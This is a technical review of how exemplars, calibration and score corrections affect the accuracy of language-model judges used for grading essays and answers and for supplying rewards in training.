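The human markers hardly agreed on how to rank the scripts either. The average Spearman correlation between two markers was 0.054, and the intraclass correlation for a single marker was 0.035. Two markers' scores for the same script differed by 6.84 marks on average. Two marks drawn at random from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation of 6.1 would differ by an average of 2 × 6.1 / √π ≈ 6.9.

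Averaging several markers removes some of the noise. If r is the correlation between two markers, the reliability of the average of k markers is

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With five markers and an r of 0.054, R is about 0.22. If a judge knew the true quality of every script, its marks would be expected to correlate with the human average at √0.22 ≈ 0.47. If its marks correlated with true quality at 0.5, the expected correlation with the human average would be about 0.24. The committee's 95 percent interval with exemplars is −0.22 to 0.28, so the results count against a near-perfect judge but not against a moderately good one. They also cannot show whether the exemplars slightly improved or worsened the order.

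Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that the human marks limit their conclusions, and say such low reliability is not unusual for short essays marked as a whole. But it is low compared with other university marking. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between first and second markers on compulsory psychology units.

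Essays with unreliable marks also make poor exemplars. The essay at the 95th percentile may have been no better than the one at the 5th. The models could learn from the exemplars that most marks fall between 61 and 71, but not much about what makes one essay better than another. The prompt also told them to use the exemplars only to calibrate their marks.

The models did not order the essays at random. DeepSeek marked them six times without exemplars, and its rankings from different runs correlated at 0.82 with no guidance and 0.85 with guidance. Those rankings had average correlations with the human ranking of 0.15 and −0.03, respectively. Authorship may explain part of DeepSeek's stable order, because the models generally gave lower marks to the essays written by AI, while the human markers gave AI and human essays nearly the same average. It is impossible to tell from these human marks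 whether the rest of DeepSeek's order reflects quality.

### Questions with a definite answer

Human and model markers agreed much better on physics questions from school exams and textbooks. Three people marked GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 of these questions, and all three agreed on 77 percent of them. The models marked the answers after being given no solution, the correct solution, or a false one. Yeadon and colleagues made the false solutions by having a model alter the correct ones, for example by changing a sign or multiplying a number by ten.

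| Committee of five models | Average error, as a share of the available marks | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No solution | 0.127 | 0.85 |
| Correct solution | 0.083 | 0.89 |
| False solution | 0.316 | 0.77 |

The false solutions more than doubled the error but mostly preserved the ranking. Yeadon and colleagues call the order "intact", which is a little too strong, since the correlation fell for every model, from 0.80 to 0.64 for GPT-5.2. On five questions worth several marks, all five models gave zero to an answer that the human markers had considered fully correct.

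Agreement with human markers on the level of marks can differ from agreement on their order. Exemplars corrected the level of the essay marks, although there was no measurable agreement on order. For the questions, agreement on order was strong, but false solutions made the level of the marks less accurate.

Three of the models agreed well with human markers without seeing any examples. They marked 1,400 scientific plots from 0 to 5 using a short description of each mark, and their marks had correlations of between 0.84 and 0.91 with the human marks. Sensible axes, labels and scales are easier to check than the quality of an argument.

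### Essays on which exemplars helped

Exemplars worked much better on essays by American secondary school students, which are marked from 1 to 6. Idowu and Almasoud (2026), in *Specialists or Generalists?*, had GPT-5.1 mark 450 of them, first with only the official rubric and then with 12 exemplars added, two for each mark. Quadratic weighted kappa rose from 0.566 to 0.717. The share of exact matches rose less, from 49.1 to 54.0 percent, or 22 more essays.

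| Human mark | Essays | Exact matches, no exemplars | Exact matches, 12 exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 11 | 14 |
| 2 | 120 | 67 | 66 |
| 3 | 168 | 97 | 91 |
| 4 | 103 | 44 | 63 |
| 5 | 26 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Matches with the human markers increased most for essays that deserved a 4 or a 5, but they also increased slightly for the weakest essays. A judge that had only become more generous would probably do worse on the weakest essays. The judge may instead be using more of the scale, distinguishing better between essays, or both.

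A rise in quadratic weighted kappa does not show which of these explanations is correct. Corsi and colleagues had three models mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities without exemplars. The models' marks were too close together. Stretching Claude Opus 4.6's marks to match the average and spread of the human ones raised its kappa from 0.393 to 0.491 without changing the order of the marks.

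Some evidence suggests that the exemplars did more than stretch GPT-5.1's scale. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, used essays from the same collection and found that redrawing the best open model's grade boundaries afterwards did not raise its kappa above about 0.60. Redrawing boundaries cannot separate two essays with the same whole-number mark, but an exemplar might lead the judge to give them different marks. However, the two studies used different models, and Idowu and Almasoud do not report a rank correlation that would settle the question.

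Exemplars may also have been more useful here than at Durham because the human marks are more reliable. Human markers agree on this collection at a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.745, so an exemplar's mark is a better guide to the essay's quality.

Only one of these comparisons included a single exemplar. In *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models*, Kubesch, Huber and Havas (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to grade school-leaving exams from 1 to 5. Software found the marked exams most similar to the one being graded and added them to the prompt.

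| Similar exams in the prompt | Quadratic weighted kappa for the final grade |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 0.38 |

One exemplar produced the highest agreement with human markers, and adding more did not help. Kubesch and colleagues doubt their own result, because the same run did less well on the separate marks for content, structure and language, and the final grades averaged from these may have matched by luck. Most of their results also come from a single run, and only one person graded each exam.

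Exact agreement on the final grade rose from 20.8 percent without exemplars to 30.8 percent with one, but the two runs may also have covered different sets of exams. The published percentages for the run without exemplars all correspond to whole numbers of exams out of 101, while those for the run with one exemplar correspond to whole numbers out of 78. If 23 exams were missing from the second run, their absence could explain part of the gain.

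The order of the exemplars also affected the grades. In another version, the model predicted each exemplar's grade and then received the correct grade. Ordering the exemplars from best to worst made later grades too harsh, and the reverse order made them too generous. This resembles the effect of the last exemplar on GPT-3.5's essay marks.

A prompt can give a model some of the information that exemplars provide without including any. Corsi and colleagues told their models how often each grade was usually awarded. This reduced the average error by about half a mark out of 100 for Claude and Gemini 3 Flash, but not for GPT-5.4, which already marked too harshly and became harsher. Corsi and colleagues chose not to use exemplars partly because results can vary so much depending on which ones are selected.

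### Longer prompts with examples

Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten newer reasoning models and reached a more favourable conclusion about judges in general. Across all their prompts and scales, the judges' average ratings of sentiment and toxicity differed from the human averages by only 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 7. The typical error on a single sentence was larger, at 0.49 points, because ratings that are too high and too low cancel out within each judge's average.

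Longer prompts with examples also improved the toxicity ratings of individual sentences, lowering the average error from 0.68 points with the simplest prompt to 0.50 with the longest. For sentiment, the error fell only from 0.39 to 0.36.

Much of the improvement in the level of the toxicity ratings came from the −3 to 3 scale, whose midpoint the models tended to misread. Without that scale, the longest prompt reduced the average deviation only from 0.14 to 0.11 points, compared with 0.21 to 0.12 when it was included.

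Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the models check answers to 600 difficult questions. Each model received the question, the correct answer and an answer from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and judged whether Gemini's answer was right. Accuracy was about 96 percent with every prompt, but what they call leniency fell from 81.3 percent with the simplest prompt to 52.4 percent with the longest.

Leniency here is the share of a judge's errors that are false accepts, not the share of all answers, or of wrong answers, that it accepts. Leniency can fall because the judge makes fewer false accepts or because it makes more false rejects. Both counts can be calculated from the reported totals, out of 12,000 verdicts for each prompt.

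| Prompt | False accepts | False rejects | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, no examples | 330 | 76 | 81.3% |
| Short, 4 examples | 283 | 103 | 73.3% |
| Long, 14 examples | 249 | 226 | 52.4% |

The long prompt removed about a quarter of the false accepts but tripled the false rejects, so total errors rose. If the false accepts had stayed at 330, the extra false rejects would still have lowered leniency to 59 percent.

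Some of those false rejects may not have been errors. When at least 90 percent of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort gave the same verdict on an answer, Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated that verdict as correct. People decided the correct verdict for only the remaining 47 answers. Of the 150 additional false rejects, 125 were on answers labelled by the models' agreement, where a judge that correctly spotted a flaw the others missed would be marked wrong.

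On the 47 answers that people settled, the long prompt raised the judges' accuracy from 61.8 to 66.3 percent. False accepts fell from 297 to 229, while false rejects rose from 62 to 87. A majority of at least 90 percent is probably right most of the time, so the long prompt may have been too strict on the easier answers and helpful on the harder ones.

As with the toxicity ratings, these results don't isolate the effect of the examples. The long prompt also included instructions to check the reasoning behind an answer and to reject the whole answer for one critical error. Those instructions alone could make a judge stricter. Separating the two effects would require testing the long instructions without the examples, and the examples with only the simple instructions.

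### Combining human marks with controlled swaps

Comparing whole set-ups helps someone choose between two prompts, because it shows which one comes closer to the human standard on the work that needs marking. Such a comparison can show a benefit, as it did for the American essays, while swapping exemplars can only show that the marks depend on which exemplar is chosen.

But a swap can show that a judge makes errors even when nobody knows the right mark, because the same answer cannot deserve two different marks. This would work for the Durham essays, where the human marks are too noisy to reveal much about order. However, a judge that gave every script 66 would pass any swap test, and only a comparison with reliable human marks would expose the problem.

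An experiment could combine the two by shuffling the marks among the exemplars. Each prompt would contain the same texts and the same set of marks, but in some prompts the best essay would carry the worst mark. If the judge's average error stayed as low, the judge would be using the exemplars mainly to learn the range of marks. If its rank correlation with human markers fell, it would have been learning from the match between each essay and its mark. Another prompt could state the range without showing any essays, much as Corsi and colleagues did with grade frequencies. The American essays would suit this experiment better than the Durham ones, because their human markers agree well enough for a change in ranking to be detectable.

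## Trials of remedies

The right remedy depends on what is wrong with the judge. Warnings and step-by-step reasoning are easy to try, but they had mixed results in reducing the influence of earlier scores. Other remedies change which examples appear in the judge's prompt or correct its output afterwards, and researchers have tried only some of them on judges.

### A lean toward one label

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction for the biases they found in GPT-3, which they called contextual calibration. It has four steps:

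1. Keep the instructions and exemplars, but replace the item with a content-free input such as "N/A".
2. Record the probability that the model gives each label.
3. For each real item, divide each label's probability by the recorded one.
4. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1, and choose the label with the highest.

In the earlier example with two film reviews, GPT-3 assigned "N/A" a probability of 61.8 percent for positive and 38.2 percent for negative. Suppose it then assigns a real review 57 percent for positive and 43 percent for negative. Dividing these by the "N/A" figures gives 0.57 / 0.618 ≈ 0.92 and 0.43 / 0.382 ≈ 1.13, which rescale to 45 and 55 percent, so the verdict changes from positive to negative.

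In log-odds, the division subtracts 0.48 from every margin. This 0.48 is b in the additive model, so the method works perfectly if the prompt shifts every item by the same amount and the content-free input measures that shift correctly.

Calibration with a content-free input often made GPT-3 much more accurate. With one exemplar, the largest model's accuracy rose from 62.1 to 77.1 percent at sorting news by topic and from 57.7 to 75.7 percent at classifying questions. On a test of whether one text follows from another, accuracy stayed at about 63 percent. The results also depended on the content-free input chosen. In one test on film reviews, accuracy was 66.5 percent without calibration, 69.1 percent with "the" as the input and 79.4 percent with "the man."

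Contextual calibration can also lower accuracy. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) tested it on a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question, and the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a Google model, fell from 81.2 to 56.9 percent. They suspect that the model favored "yes" because "N/A" in the sentence seemed to match "N/A" in the question, which is unrelated to the exemplar. A judge that compares an answer with a reference would have the same problem, because two copies of "N/A" do match.

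Putting "N/A" only where the student's answer goes does not solve this. "N/A" is a bad answer to "Why is the sky blue?", and a good judge might accept it with a probability of 5 percent. Calibration would treat this low probability as a bias and correct for it, which would raise another poor answer's probability of acceptance from 10 percent to 68 percent, so that it would pass. On a scale from 0 to 10, it is unclear what mark a neutral answer should get, so a grading task may have no neutral input.

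A judge that compares two answers is easier to test, because it can be given the same answer twice. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) tests how often a judge picks a winner between identical answers. It also includes pairs in which one answer is known to be better, which would detect a judge that called everything a tie.

Zhou and colleagues proposed batch calibration, which uses real items instead of the artificial one. It averages the model's probability for each label over a batch of unlabelled items, then subtracts that average from each item's probability for the label. With two labels, the judge accepts an item if its probability of "Yes" is above the batch average.

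| Average accuracy on 13 tasks, one exemplar | PaLM 2-S | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 66.2% | 75.2% |
| Contextual calibration | 62.4% | 77.8% |
| Batch calibration | 74.4% | 81.1% |

About ten unlabelled items were enough for good results. But the batch average reflects the quality of the items as well as the model's bias. If ten correct answers have probabilities between 80 and 95 percent, averaging 88, batch calibration marks those below 88 as wrong. Zhou and colleagues also offer a version that uses labelled items to decide how much of the average to subtract, which could limit this problem.

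Ahmad and colleagues recommend calibration for judges but did not test it on their own. With their accept-heavy prompt, the judge accepted 86 percent of 200 answers about NExT-QA videos and made 73 errors. We can roughly estimate the effect of calibration by assuming that it would move the threshold to the midpoint and leave d′ at 0.84. Acceptance would then fall to about 52 percent, close to the human rate of 56.5 percent, but the judge would still make about 68 errors.

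### Dependence on the exemplars and their order

The simplest precaution is to balance the labels. Ahmad and colleagues found that balanced examples avoided the inflated acceptance rate, but the judge still agreed poorly with people on individual answers. Across all the prompts, kappa was between 0.17 and 0.36, compared with about 0.69 between the two human markers.

They also advise researchers to use at least four exemplar draws, report the mean and standard deviation, and include a zero-shot baseline. Four is a low minimum because the one-shot results on NExT-QA had a standard deviation of 6.8 points between draws. An average over four draws would therefore have a 95 percent interval of about ±11 points, and it would take about eight draws to distinguish the average gain of 5.9 points from zero.

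Using four exemplars per prompt did not solve the problem on NExT-QA, where acceptance rates ranged over 28.6 points, compared with 18.1 points for single exemplars. Excluding the accept-heavy set reduces the four-exemplar range to 4.2 points.

Averaging over draws has a limit that a simple formula shows. Suppose that a judge's error on an answer is B + e, where B is the same for every exemplar and e varies from one draw to the next, with a mean of zero and a variance of v. If the judge marks the answer with m independent draws, the average mark has an expected squared error of

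B² + v/m.

With B at 0.5 points and v at 0.64, the typical error (the square root of this) falls quickly at first and then hardly at all:

| Draws | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.54 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 |

If all the examples come from a teacher who likes long answers, B includes their shared influence. B also includes any preference the model already had.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a shared bias of this kind in judges of short stories. The researchers chose exemplars and models to match human ratings of older stories. The resulting combination of judges correlated with those ratings at 0.644, compared with about 0.51 for an earlier zero-shot judge. They then used the combination on 60 new pairs of stories, each with one story from a reasoning model. It preferred the reasoning model's story in 98.3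 percent of pairs, while seven human readers gave those stories 55.2 percent of their votes. All five judge set-ups leaned the same way, so averaging them would not have removed the bias.

The readers disagreed so much that their votes are a weak standard for judging any single pair. But the votes still show a problem in the comparison of DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, where R1 won 95 percent of the judge's verdicts and only 42.9 percent of the readers' votes.

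*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) makes the same point about combining different judges or reversing the order of answers. Its judges' verbosity ratings correlated with text length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. More judges of the same kind would give similar ratings, which would still differ from people's.

Voting over different orders has a similar limit when one prompt contains many items to judge. Xie and Alanwar had models judge each batch in up to nine orders and took a majority vote. They then counted the decisions that still differed between two random divisions of the items into batches.

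| Orders in the vote | Share of the changed decisions that remained |
|---|---|
| 3 | 71–76% |
| 5 | 60–69% |
| 9 | 52–60% |

Judging each batch in nine orders cost nine times as much as judging it in one and removed less than half of the changes. The neighbours in a batch stay the same in every order, so their influence acts like B. Voting over fifteen different batches varies the neighbours too, but 8.4 to 17.8 percent of decisions still differed from those the model made on single items. Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one at a time. Reusing the stored computation for the shared instructions recovers most of the savings from batching.

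A carefully chosen set of orders can be more efficient than random ones. Li and Ding recommend Williams squares, a design from the 1940s. For four items, the orders could be:

```
A B D C
B C A D
C D B A
D A C B
```

Each item appears once in every position and directly follows every other item once. When the best items are close in quality, this design can identify the best one more reliably than the same number of random orders.

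Li and Ding show that random orders and simple averaging are also sound for finding the best item, provided that it is far enough ahead. These methods are not sound for comparing the quality of two groups. Suppose that both proposals in one group have log-odds of acceptance of 1, while those in the other have −1 and 3. Both groups have the same average quality on this scale, but the first group's acceptance rate is 73 percent and the second's is 61 percent. More runs will not close that gap. Li and Ding instead fit their regression to the verdicts and compare the estimated qualities. Someone who only wants to know how many proposals the judge will accept can still use the plain rates.

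The order of examples in a prompt sometimes makes little difference. In *Towards Human-Level Text Coding with LLMs*, Lupo, Magnusson and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 classify descriptions of fathers in Swedish policy documents, with 15 examples in three random orders. The F1 score, averaged over the categories, ranged from 53.5 to 54.9. They suggest choosing the order that performs best on a set of human-labelled texts. With differences this small, the best order may have scored highest by chance, and checking this would require a new set of texts.

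### More exemplars, and the letters A and B

*Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help Long-Context LLM Judges?* (Song, Zheng and Luo, 2024) was an early test of much larger exemplar sets. GPT-4o gave marks from 1 to 10 to a Llama model's answers to school mathematics problems. Without exemplars, nearly half of its marks changed when it marked the same answers again. Song and colleagues then added as many as 128 exemplars, with marks and explanations that GPT-4o had written earlier.

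The marks became more consistent as the number of exemplars grew, until the gain levelled off at 64. Exemplars without explanations hardly helped. GPT-4o also preferred the judgments it had made with many exemplars to its zero-shot ones. But no person had checked the exemplars' marks or the final ones, so this is evidence of consistency, not accuracy. A model given 128 examples of its own marking may just reproduce its existing tendencies more closely.

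These comparisons also revealed what Song and colleagues call symbol bias. Judges' prompts usually label the first answer A and the second B. When the researchers swapped the letters but left the answers in place, GPT-4o's preferences changed. An apparent preference for the first answer may therefore be partly a preference for the letter A. Swapping the answers cannot separate these two preferences if the first answer is always labeled A. To correct for both, the researchers run all four combinations of position and letter and combine the verdicts, so that neither answer benefits from where it appears or how it is labeled.

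### Marks that are too high or too low

Human marks can correct the level of a judge's scores without any change to the prompt. *LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit from August 2026, tested this on 977 Brazilian school essays marked out of 1,000. The simplest method calculates the average difference between the judge's marks and human marks on a sample of essays, then subtracts it from all the judge's marks. The audit pre-registered its main hypotheses and analyses, but the test of remedies was a later, exploratory addition.

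| Correction | Human-marked essays | Typical error on other essays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Subtract the average difference | 10 | 167 |
| Subtract the average difference | 30 | 162 |
| Subtract the average difference | 100 | 160 |
| Fit a straight line | 100 | 154 |
| Match the whole distribution of marks | 100 | 178 |

The errors are root-mean-square errors, averaged over twelve judges. Thirty essays achieved about 95 percent of the improvement that 100 did, but that improvement was only a sixth of the original error. The straight line also stretches or compresses the scale, but its advantage is too small to be sure of.

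The correction made a large difference at a pass mark of 600. One of the harshest judges, Amazon's Nova Lite, failed 56 percent of all the essays although their human marks were high enough to pass. After correction with 100 marked essays, this fell to 10 percent, but another 16 percent now passed when they should have failed, so about a quarter of the decisions were still wrong.

A correction also goes out of date when the model or prompt changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, so each version needed its own correction. Marking 20 fixed essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes in the audit, while the smallest, a shift of 19 points, took about 100 essays. Changing the rubric also shifted the marks. A new exemplar can do the same, although the audit did not vary exemplars, so it makes sense to remeasure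 the correction with the exact prompt in use.

Subtracting a constant from a judge's marks cannot correct the order in which it ranks the answers. In the invented example of five answers about the sky, the judge with one exemplar gave A to E the marks 5, 4, 6, 8 and 9, while the examiner gave 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8. The judge's marks were 1.2 points too high on average. Subtracting 1.2 from each gives 3.8, 2.8, 4.8, 6.8 and 7.8, and reduces the mean absolute error from 1.2 to 0.72. C now fails, as it should, but A is still above B and the Spearman correlation is still 0.9. Any other rule that keeps higher marks above lower ones would also leave the ranking unchanged.

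To change the order of the answers, a correction needs information besides the judge's mark. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) uses human preferences to correct a judge's confidence separately for different kinds of comparison, such as those in which one answer is much longer. Suppose a judge is 60 percent confident in the longer answer, but people prefer the longer answer in only 45 percent of such cases. The correction reverses these verdicts but not equally confident verdicts on answers of similar length. The paper reports better predictions of human preferences on five benchmarks. It does not test biases that come from exemplars, and correcting many kinds of comparison separately requires more human labels than estimating a single average.

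### An audit of a working judge

Suppose a company uses a language model to accept or reject a support assistant's answers and wants to add one example to the model's prompt. It first collects 200 past answers and uses the same set throughout. Two people independently label each answer good or bad, then settle their disagreements, ending with 100 of each.

The company runs the judge without an exemplar, then with exemplars based on four randomly drawn questions. Each exemplar has two versions, one with a good answer labelled "accept" and one with a bad answer labelled "reject". Swapping the answer along with the label keeps both versions honest. These are the invented results:

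| Exemplar | Label | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected | Total errors | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
| Draw 1 | Accept | 34 | 16 | 50 | 118 |
| Draw 1 | Reject | 22 | 26 | 48 | 96 |
| Draw 2 | Accept | 30 | 18 | 48 | 112 |
| Draw 2 | Reject | 18 | 30 | 48 | 88 |
| Draw 3 | Accept | 42 | 24 | 66 | 118 |
| Draw 3 | Reject | 30 | 34 | 64 | 96 |
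| Draw 4 | Accept | 28 | 18 | 46 | 110 |
| Draw 4 | Reject | 18 | 28 | 46 | 90 |

A second run without an exemplar changes only 4 of the 200 verdicts, so random variation between runs explains little of this.

In every draw, the judge accepts 20 to 24 more answers with the "accept" version than with the "reject" version, but the total number of errors hardly changes, so the label mainly moves the judge's threshold. If the company had tried only the first exemplar and counted only rejected good answers, it would have seen them drop from 30 to 16 and missed the 14 extra bad answers that the judge accepted.

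Balancing the labels would not help with draw 3, because it causes at least 16 more errors than any other draw with the same label. Its exemplar is worth reading, since it may show an unusual question or an answer that is hard to classify.

The other three draws average about 48 errors, two fewer than with no exemplar. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and leaving out draw 3 after seeing its results makes the exemplars look better than they are. If bad answers do more harm than lost good ones, the company has no good reason yet to add an exemplar. If it still wants to use the exemplar from draw 4, it should test it on another set of human-judged answers first.

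## Consequences for reward models and scalable oversight

A company that uses a judge to check its support assistant's answers can also use the judge's scores as rewards to train the assistant. An example in the judge's prompt can then affect what the assistant writes.

The simplest method is best-of-n selection, in which the assistant writes several responses to a request, the judge scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. Reinforcement learning changes the assistant's weights so that highly rewarded responses become more likely. A judge can also compare pairs of responses to produce training data for a separate reward model, which then scores responses during reinforcement learning.

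*Reward Auditor* (2025) describes generative reward models, judges that discuss two responses in words and then name the better one. The reward for response A is the log-probability of the verdict "A" rather than a written score, so an exemplar that makes this verdict more probable directly raises the reward.

A separately trained reward model usually takes only the request and the response as input, but an exemplar can still influence it through training labels produced by a prompted judge. If a long exemplar made the judge score long answers higher, the reward model would learn that preference, and deleting the exemplar afterward would not remove it. Swapping exemplars is a quick way to test a prompted judge, but testing a reward model this way would require relabelling the data and retraining the model.

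### Early preference labelling with examples

*Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, describes an early system of this kind. A language model chose the less harmful of two responses according to one of 16 written principles, and its prompt also contained several examples of the task. The researchers trained a reward model on its choices for 182,831 pairs and on human judgments of helpfulness. They got much better results when they used the model's probabilities as labels instead of recording only the winner. Such labels should also limit the harm from a weak bias. A bias that moves a probability from 45 to 57 percent changes the label slightly, but it would reverse a label that recorded only the winner.

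Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, measured the effect of the examples. They asked PaLM 2 which of two responses was better, and compared its choices with human preferences. These are the rates of agreement with their basic instructions:

| Exemplars | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 67.1% | 71.7% |
| 2 | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |

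Exemplars helped only with harmlessness. The small declines on the other tasks could be due to chance, since each task had 3,000 to 4,000 pairs. But with more detailed instructions, eight exemplars lowered agreement on summaries from 77.4 to 69.8 percent, too large a drop to dismiss as chance.

Lee and colleagues tried ten random exemplars for the summaries to check whether they had chosen a poor one. The best only matched the zero-shot result. They suggest that the model already understood summaries and helpfulness well enough. Even the gain on harmlessness depended on the rest of the prompt. When the model had detailed instructions and reasoned before choosing, adding two exemplars lowered agreement from 70.1 to 69.2 percent.

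### One scored exemplar on RewardBench 2

In a newer test from the company Composo AI, Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, used 1,753 items from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Each item has one correct response and three worse ones. GPT-5.4 scored each response separately from 1 to 10, and it got an item right only if it scored the correct response higher than each of the other three.

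Some prompts also contained a scored response to a different query. That query came from the same category, such as mathematics or safety, except in the last row of the table.

| Exemplar | Accuracy, one score per response | Accuracy, average of eight scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Correct response | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Incorrect response | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
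| From another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

When the judge scored each response once, a single exemplar raised accuracy by about 1 to 2 percentage points. An exemplar from another category helped as much as a correct response from the same category, so the gain probably had little to do with information about the category. Averaging eight scores per response removed the benefit: accuracy was 81.7 percent with an incorrect response as the exemplar and 81.5 percent with no exemplar.

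The exemplar's score came from GPT-5.4 itself, so the score could not contain information about how the model's scale differed from a human one. At most, it could make the four separate scores more consistent with one another.

A written criterion worked better. Lail and Markham added one sentence for each category, such as an instruction to check that mathematical reasoning is valid. Accuracy rose to 74.7 percent with single scores and 83.6 percent with eight scores. Adding an incorrect response to this prompt as an example did not help; accuracy was 82.6 percent.

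### Whether fewer ties explain the gain

In this test, a tie for first place counts as an error even if the correct response is among those tied. With no exemplar and single scores, the correct response won outright on 71.7 percent of items, and 20.4 percent ended in a tie. If all of these were ties for first place, a wrong response won outright on the remaining 7.9 percent.

Averaging eight scores reduced ties to 4.5 percent, but the wrong response won outright more often, in 14.0 percent of cases. On balance, about 62 percent of the broken ties went to the correct response. An exemplar that broke ties with the same success would need to reduce them by only 3.4 points, to 17.0 percent, to produce the largest gain in the table. The written criterion reduced them to 17.4 percent, so a drop of this size is plausible.

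Lail and Markham do not report tie rates for the prompts with exemplars, so a drop in ties could explain the whole gain. It would also explain why the gain disappeared after averaging, which had already broken most of the ties. The share of outright wrong winners would help settle the question. If it fell below 7.9 percent with the exemplar, the exemplar would have done more than break ties.

Breaking a tie correctly is useful, but the test overstates the benefit. A real system has to choose a response, and when one of two tied responses is correct, a random choice is right half the time. If every tie were of this kind, choosing at random would raise the zero-shot accuracy from 71.7 to 81.9 percent with single scores and from 81.5 to 83.8 percent with the average of eight. The advantage of averaging would then shrink from 9.8 to 1.9 percentage points.

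A more direct way to avoid ties is to have the judge compare responses instead of scoring them separately. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested both methods on 7,000 pairs of responses. GPT-5 tied on 59.8 percent of the pairs when it scored the responses separately and on 3.9 percent when it compared them. With comparisons, it achieved 61.2 percent of the possible improvement over random choice, up from 21.1 percent, although some unusually easy pairs inflate these figures. Another is to average the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, as Lee and colleagues did when they used a judge's scores directly as rewards. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that such averages often pick the better response when the most probable scores are tied.

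### Four responses to one request

Suppose a judge scores four responses from 0 to 10, and D is the best, followed by C, B and A. Many reinforcement learning systems use group-normalised rewards, as did the experiments in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026). Each response's reward is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive rewards more likely and those with negative rewards less likely.

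| Effect of the exemplar | Scores for A, B, C, D | Best-of-four choice | Normalised rewards for A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 4, 5, 7, 8 | D | −1.26, −0.63, 0.63, 1.26 |
| All scores rise by 1 | 5, 6, 8, 9 | D | −1.26, −0.63, 0.63, 1.26 |
| All scores rise by 3, up to the maximum of 10 | 7, 8, 10, 10 | C or D | −1.35, −0.58, 0.96, 0.96 |
| C rises by 2 because it resembles the exemplar | 4, 5, 9, 8 | C | −1.21, −0.73, 1.21, 0.73 |

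A uniform shift changes neither the choice nor the rewards. It also preserves every pairwise preference, so it would not affect a reward model trained on those preferences. But a ceiling on the scores can hide the difference between C and D, and a shift that depends on similarity to the exemplar can make the wrong response win.

Even a uniform shift in scores can affect training when rewards depend on a pass mark. Suppose a response earns a reward of 1 if it scores at least 6, and 0 otherwise. Without the exemplar, only C and D pass, and the normalised rewards for A to D are −1, −1, 1 and 1. If every score rises by 1, B also passes, and training encourages it as much as D. If every score rises by 2, all four pass, and the rewards give no information about which response is better. Ahmad and colleagues found leniency on this scale with accept-heavy exemplars.

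A stricter judge creates a different risk, because a single wrong acceptance can have a large effect when the judge rejects everything else. If every score falls by 2, only D passes, and its normalised reward rises from 1 to 1.73. In the groups of eight that Lyu and colleagues used, an accepted response receives a reward of about 2.5 if it is the only one accepted, and about 0.35 if it is one of seven.

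### Which errors a trained model learns

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied how a judge's errors affect the model it trains. In 814 runs, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected one earned 0, and "I don't know" earned 0.5.

When a judge rewarded a single wrong answer, the model memorized it for that question, but only 9 percent of the effect carried over to new questions. Errors about a whole kind of question did carry over. The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that a Llama model answered correctly. In one experiment, Yue and Vance changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. The trained model refused to name 5 percent of the other former capitals it could name before training when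 all 12 answers were accepted, and 90 percent when all 12 were rejected.

Models also picked up the form of rewarded answers. In all eight runs with a grader that rewarded long answers, the models gave longer answers to new questions.

These judges saw only a question and an answer, so applying the results to exemplars is an inference. If an exemplar causes scattered errors, training on the judge's scores should pass on few of them. If it makes the judge favour long answers or become less confident on one kind of question, training could turn that into a general tendency. Overall accuracy and the share of "I don't know" answers did not reveal the capitals that the model no longer got right, so an audit of a judge used for training should also count errors separately for each kind of question.

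A better benchmark score does not guarantee a better reward. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed test than those that answered immediately, but this order often reversed when the judges supplied rewards. The 1 or 2 points that an example added on RewardBench 2 might therefore bring no benefit in training.

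### Reward models that read examples

Researchers have also trained reward models to take their standard from examples in the prompt. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes one such model, for which each example is a request with a better and a worse response. With one example, the model's accuracy on RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models, was 60.5 percent, rising to 67.6 percent with eight and 70.8 percent with 64. A conventional reward model with no examples scored 70.2 percent.

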